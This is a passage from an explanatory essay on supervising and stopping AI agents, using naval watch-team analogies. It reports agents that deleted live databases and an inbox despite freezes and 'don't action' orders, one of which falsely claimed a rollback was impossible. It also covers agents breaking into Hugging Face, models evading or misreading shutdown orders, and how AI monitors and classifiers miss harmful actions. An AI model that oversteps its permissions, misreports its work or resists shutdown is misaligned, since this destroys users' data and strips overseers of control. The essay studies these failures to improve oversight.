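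A lone supervisor is nominally the officer in charge but, unlike a TAO on watch, is also trying to finish a separate piece of work. The supervisor also has nobody at the next console with a duty to object. The closest substitute is the agent itself. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but only 11 percent of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation before acting. The database agent that misread "unused accounts" would have had no reason to ask, because it was confident in its reading.

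Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long unbroken runs of approvals, which can restore part of what a watch team provides. But reviewers who rotate in may not know about existing problems. On the *Gettysburg*, a new watch took over without knowing that the IFF was faulty.

Agents can also fill some of the team's roles. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with several agents at an X-ray facility. The person detected 12 percent of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. These figures are based on visible corrections, so they probably leave out errors nobody noticed. Agents often found faults through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The agents also corrected the person, as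 when the person said no data had come in yet and the lead agent pointed to the files on disk.

### A safety lead among the agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that make careful choices alone still do so in a team. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. They repeated the test with five of Anthropic's models, typically about 30 times for each arrangement.

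One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to $1,445. An average of $1,000 would cover treatment for only 14.

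The teams' programs missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. On a second job, a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will do from a single agent's results, or from the same team's results on another job.

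The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams less often tested the complete sepsis program, discovered that it was harming patients, or tried to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The explanation fit the news recommender less well.

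The researchers tried several obvious remedies, but none worked reliably. They had coders review one another's work, added dedicated reviewers, told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and opened a group chat. The chat partly helped two of the models on the sepsis job. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap on that job either.

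The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing the work and for one coder to become the safety lead, responsible for the complete system and authorized to change any file. Appointing a lead without the specification helped with most models, but not consistently. The specification did not lead the agents to test more, so it seems to have worked instead by making each coder more cautious.

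The instruction that made every coder responsible closely resembles forceful backup in a CIC. It failed among the agents, as forceful backup had failed on the *Gettysburg*. Rank and stress, which people often blame when sailors keep quiet, hardly explain the silence of a coding agent. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is usually sensible for an agent. But no coder's task included the safety of the whole system.

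Naming somebody is not enough, however. The strike group's battle watch captain could use the admiral's veto but did not do so in time. The agents' safety lead could run the finished program on patient records and repair it before anyone relied on it, but an officer can't test a missile shot before firing. The finding should therefore apply best to work that somebody can test before it takes effect.

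The experiment covers only one company's models, and its safety score counts only the sepsis cases caught, so a program that treated everybody would score perfectly. The experiment also doesn't rule out agents correcting one another. At the X-ray facility, 40 to 55 percent of corrections involved more than one AI agent. Those agents were often fixing mistakes they could find in code or logs, which is easier than deciding whose job it is to object to a dangerous compromise.

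### The automated watchstander

Companies increasingly use other AI models to monitor agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to a person. It can find signs of intent but can't prevent the action. Claude Code's classifier can block an action before it happens. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't use that reasoning to influence its decision. Either monitor can judge only the activity that somebody has connected it to.

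Anthropic also ran its classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study. It blocked 89 percent of them, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent, and it did no worse late in a session. The classifier does less well when the danger is subtler. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions.

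With those two rates, the user who receives 50,000 requests a year would get about 240 alarms instead, roughly one per working day. About 41 of them, or one in six, would be real. A person can take alarms seriously when they are that infrequent and that often real. The monitor would miss eight or nine harmful requests a year.

People don't always notice when an AI agent oversteps, or stop it when they are warned. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. In one group in Yan's study, an AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, but the group also approved 43 percent of the requests to read private messages.

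A monitor adds most when it catches what the other watchers miss. A rough check of Anthropic's figures suggests that the testers seldom did this. They stopped only six (5 percent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some commands evidently looked harmless to both, and adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

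A monitor may have even more in common with the agent it watches, especially if both run on similar models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical content not attributed to them. The effect is strongest when a model produces and rates an action in the same turn. A separate reviewer that doesn't see the agent's explanations should reduce this bias, but two models with similar training may still misread an instruction in the same way.

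In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent that goes too far has often made the same mistake. A second model can only guess what the user meant by "clean up", so it is worth asking the user, even one who has stopped reading commands.

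## Stopping an AI agent and taking back control

Stopping an AI agent that has gone wrong can mean blocking new actions, halting an action in progress, undoing a completed one, or resuming the work by hand. The Navy uses different orders and devices for these, and an agent's supervisor needs to know which of them a stop button performs.

| Act | On an Aegis ship | With an AI agent | What may remain |
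|---|---|---|---|
| Block new actions | "Cease fire", or turning the firing key to red | Interrupt the agent or revoke its credentials | Commands already on their way |
| Halt an action in progress | "Hold fire", which destroys missiles in flight | Cancel the command or end the process running it | The part already finished |
| Undo a completed action | Nothing, once a missile has hit | Restore a backup or cancel a delayed deletion | Emails, payments and other outside effects |
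| Resume by hand | Switch to Manual | A person finishes the job | Doubt about what the agent had done |

The biggest advantage AI agents have over missiles is that their actions are easier to undo. A company can often restore a file that an agent deleted, if someone arranged for this beforehand, while a crew can't bring back an aircraft it has hit.

No single control performs all four acts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A halt at any of these is partial. If the provider stops the model from producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the owner cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another. Cutting the power may destroy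 the logs that would show what happened, and it doesn't recall a message the agent has sent. A complete shutdown blocks new actions but doesn't repair damage already done.

### Three deletions

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. His project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

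The second case involved Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier conversation to make room, and it lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails. Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it continued. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she said (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ended its processes on the Mac mini.

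Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wiped the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue had first tried the agent on a "toy" inbox, but that could not have exposed the fault because a small inbox doesn't fill the agent's memory.

In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on one of Anthropic's models, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live data. The deletion took about nine seconds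 and required no confirmation, and the backups appeared to be gone as well. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described 30 hours of disruption.

### The time budget for a deletion

Anyone watching the PocketOS agent had nine seconds to notice the deletion, decide what to do and act. In practice they had even less time because, as Crane points out, the agent deleted everything with a single request to Railway. Interrupting the agent after it sent that request would probably have made no difference, and someone would have had to halt the deletion at Railway.

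Lemkin may have had even less time. The Replit agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". Its account is unreliable, since it was wrong about the rollback, but a database command can easily run that fast. The freeze should have blocked the command in advance, making its speed irrelevant, but it was evidently an instruction to the agent and not a barrier. Replit later separated development databases from live ones, which does create a barrier.

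Yue had more time, because her agent was working through the inbox while she watched. She noticed the problem and decided what to do in time to send two orders, so most of the delay came from the third step, acting. With a working stop control on her phone, she would not have had to run to stop the agent.

When an agent does damage gradually, even a late stop can prevent some of it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, so the incident is doubtful, but the figures make a useful example. At a steady 468 files a second, a user who stopped the agent after 10 seconds would lose about 10 percent of the files. A user who took a minute because they had to run to another computer would lose 58 percent.

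For a deletion that happens all at once, it makes more sense to lengthen the time before harm occurs. Railway already did this for people who used its website. Abdelwahab, an engineer there, explains that the company schedules such deletions for 48 hours later and lets the customer cancel them. But the agent sent its request through a separate route meant for software, where deletion was immediate. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the delay to that route. A 48-hour delay would have outlasted the whole 30-hour disruption.

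PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept separate disaster backups, which Railway's staff used to restore the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. Not everyone has such backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show could not air.

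### Giving the order

Any person would have understood Yue's two orders, but the software handles a message differently depending on its exact wording. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists the fixed phrases, such as "stop" and "halt", that abort the agent's run when the user sends one as a whole message. By default, the software passes any other message to the model at its next step, as guidance for the work in progress. A frightened user could easily type "Stop deleting my email", which is not on the list, without realizing that the run would continue until the model had read and interpreted the message.

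Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. But in a version numbered for 24 February, the day after the incident database's date for the case, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" to its list of stop phrases, and began to accept exclamation marks. This helps, but no list can cover everything people might type in a hurry. A button that always does the same thing would be safer. Naval crews face a similar danger with "hold fire" and "cease fire".

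Whoever sees the error must also be able to give the order to stop. People outside the *Gettysburg*'s crew saw its mistake, but the order to stop took almost five minutes to come. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could see the attack but could block it only on its own systems, while OpenAI, which could have shut down the agents, had not yet connected them with the attack.

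The law gives little guidance on who should have the power to stop an AI agent. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Perez objects that the act doesn't settle who may order a halt or on what evidence. Older industries have better rules. In California's oil refineries, for example, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the operator in charge of the unit may order one.

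People may not press a stop button even when anyone is allowed to. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that an office with AI agents should tell its staff that pausing one is everyone's responsibility.

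Letting anyone stop an agent is risky. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The shutdown alone would have been a nuisance, but losing the files and the privileges did real damage. A company could therefore let anyone pause an agent but require proof of identity from anyone who wants to delete its files, change its permissions or restart it.

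Finally, the supervisor has to know when information is unreliable. Lemkin believed the agent when it told him a rollback was impossible, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Railway's website made PocketOS's backups look unavailable when Railway still had copies. Yue evidently had no warning that her agent had lost its instruction to wait. These supervisors were in much the same position as the new watch on the *Gettysburg*.

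Software could at least show which standing instructions are still in force and warn the user when it compresses a conversation. After an accident, the user should check the damage with the hosting provider or in the system's records, because the agent's explanation is weak evidence, even when it sounds apologetic. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

### When the agent can reason about the order

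The naval model fits AI agents least well when it comes to stopping them. A missile may fail to receive the command to destroy itself, but it can't conclude that the officer did not mean it. An AI agent often receives an order to stop as text, mixed in with its task and the files it has read, and has to work out what the text means. It might take the order for a trick by an attacker, read it as a deadline and hurry, or decide to finish a nearly complete task first. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found all of these responses among current models, although the models obeyed most orders to stop. Most models obeyed more reliably when they could verify the sender.

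An AI agent can have a reason to avoid being shut down even if it doesn't fear shutdown. If its goal is to finish a database migration, for example, it can't do that once it has been switched off. Theorists have long argued that the same is true of almost any goal. The Aegis computer has no comparable reason to keep running.

An obedient agent can also be hard to stop if it has started other processes. OpenClaw's stop phrases end the agent's run, but stopping a background process takes a separate command, and according to OpenClaw's instructions, the user should ask the agent to run it. This is convenient when the agent is working properly, but a user whose agent is malfunctioning has to rely on that same agent to stop the processes it started.

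Active resistance still seems to be a small part of the problem in everyday use. Perez analyzed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and classified only two as cases of a system resisting a stop. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, though it may not have reasoned about the order. But only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, and most of those were vehicles or other physical machines, so the count is weak evidence of how the newest software agents will behave.

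The most convincing reply, as with limits set in advance, is to put the controls where the agent can't reach them. As Perez explains, a model's output becomes an action only when ordinary software carries it out. If the owner revokes the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses), the database will reject its commands, however the model responds to the order to stop. The firing key on an Aegis ship works on the same principle.

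Revoking an agent's credentials and ending its processes works only if the owner knows every credential the agent holds and every process it has started. The PocketOS agent had a key with full permissions at Railway, and revoking a different key would have achieved nothing. The agent must also be unable to reach the stop control. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that were there to shut the plant down safely. An owner should therefore manage the stop control from an account that the agent can't access, preferably on another machine. Yue's computer met part of this requirement, because she could end the processes there whatever the agent did, but she was in a different room.

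Many systems have no such control. In 35 of Perez's incidents, nobody stopped the agent, and a stop was possible in principle but not available. The technical means were missing in 30 of these and the legal authority in the other five. These figures are rough, because the two AI models that did the initial classification agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of all the incidents. Most of the 30 also involved vehicles and robots. Still, the figures suggest that a law giving somebody the power to stop agents would often achieve little unless developers also built a way to stop them.

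Developers can also train models to accept correction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine uncertain about its own objective will let people switch it off, because a person's wish to stop it is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods, but not all, keep a system from learning to avoid interruptions. These results give developers a goal, but they do not guarantee that a particular model will stop when told to.

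A model trained to obey every order to stop will also obey false ones. Biyani and colleagues found that the models most likely to obey a genuine order also tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake one. An agent trained to stop on command therefore also needs a way to verify who is giving the order.

Revoking an AI agent's credentials works even if the agent objects, but it may leave a job half done. An agent trained to cooperate can finish or reverse the current step, end the processes it started and list what is still pending. The owner should ask for a clean stop first if there is time, and should be able to cut off access without the agent's help if there isn't.

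### What a pause costs

A warship may be under attack, but most agents are not, so their owners can pause them on slight suspicion. If a monitor raises 240 alarms a year and the user pauses the agent for ten minutes each time, the agent loses 40 hours of work, in short breaks that few people would notice. One mistake disrupted PocketOS for 30 hours. Where the losses are roughly like these, the agent should stop whenever the supervisor is in doubt.

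Live cyber defense is the clearest exception. Perez quotes OpenAI's account that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped the intrusion. If Hugging Face had paused its agents to check each decision, the intruders would have gained time. An attacker might even send a false stop order to gain that time. A defender might do better to restrict its agents than to stop them. For example, the agents could maintain existing blocks and isolate infected machines while a person approves anything more drastic. The commanders who put Patriot launchers in standby had a similar idea, although the way they did it led to another accident.

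Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. A chemical plant holds material under heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt may cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. An agent that controls such equipment needs the same kind of sequence. The problem is milder in office work. If someone stops an agent between withdrawing money from one account and depositing it in another, the books will be wrong until a person corrects them.

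Stopping a system also causes more disruption when more people depend on it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders who had special access to one of them. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. People may hesitate to use a control that can only stop everything, because of the disruption it would cause.

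When pausing the work would cause harm, somebody has to be ready to resume it by hand. The Navy's first computerized ships kept their plotting boards for this reason. A company that relies on agents for cyber defense would need people with their own access to the systems and enough recent practice to use it. They would also need a record of what the agent had done and left pending.

The owner should also find out what went wrong before restarting the agent. After Yue complained, her agent said it would save her instruction as a permanent rule, in a file that survives when the software compresses a conversation. That would address the immediate cause, but removing the agent's permission to delete email would be a stronger fix. She could still ask it which emails to delete, then delete them herself.
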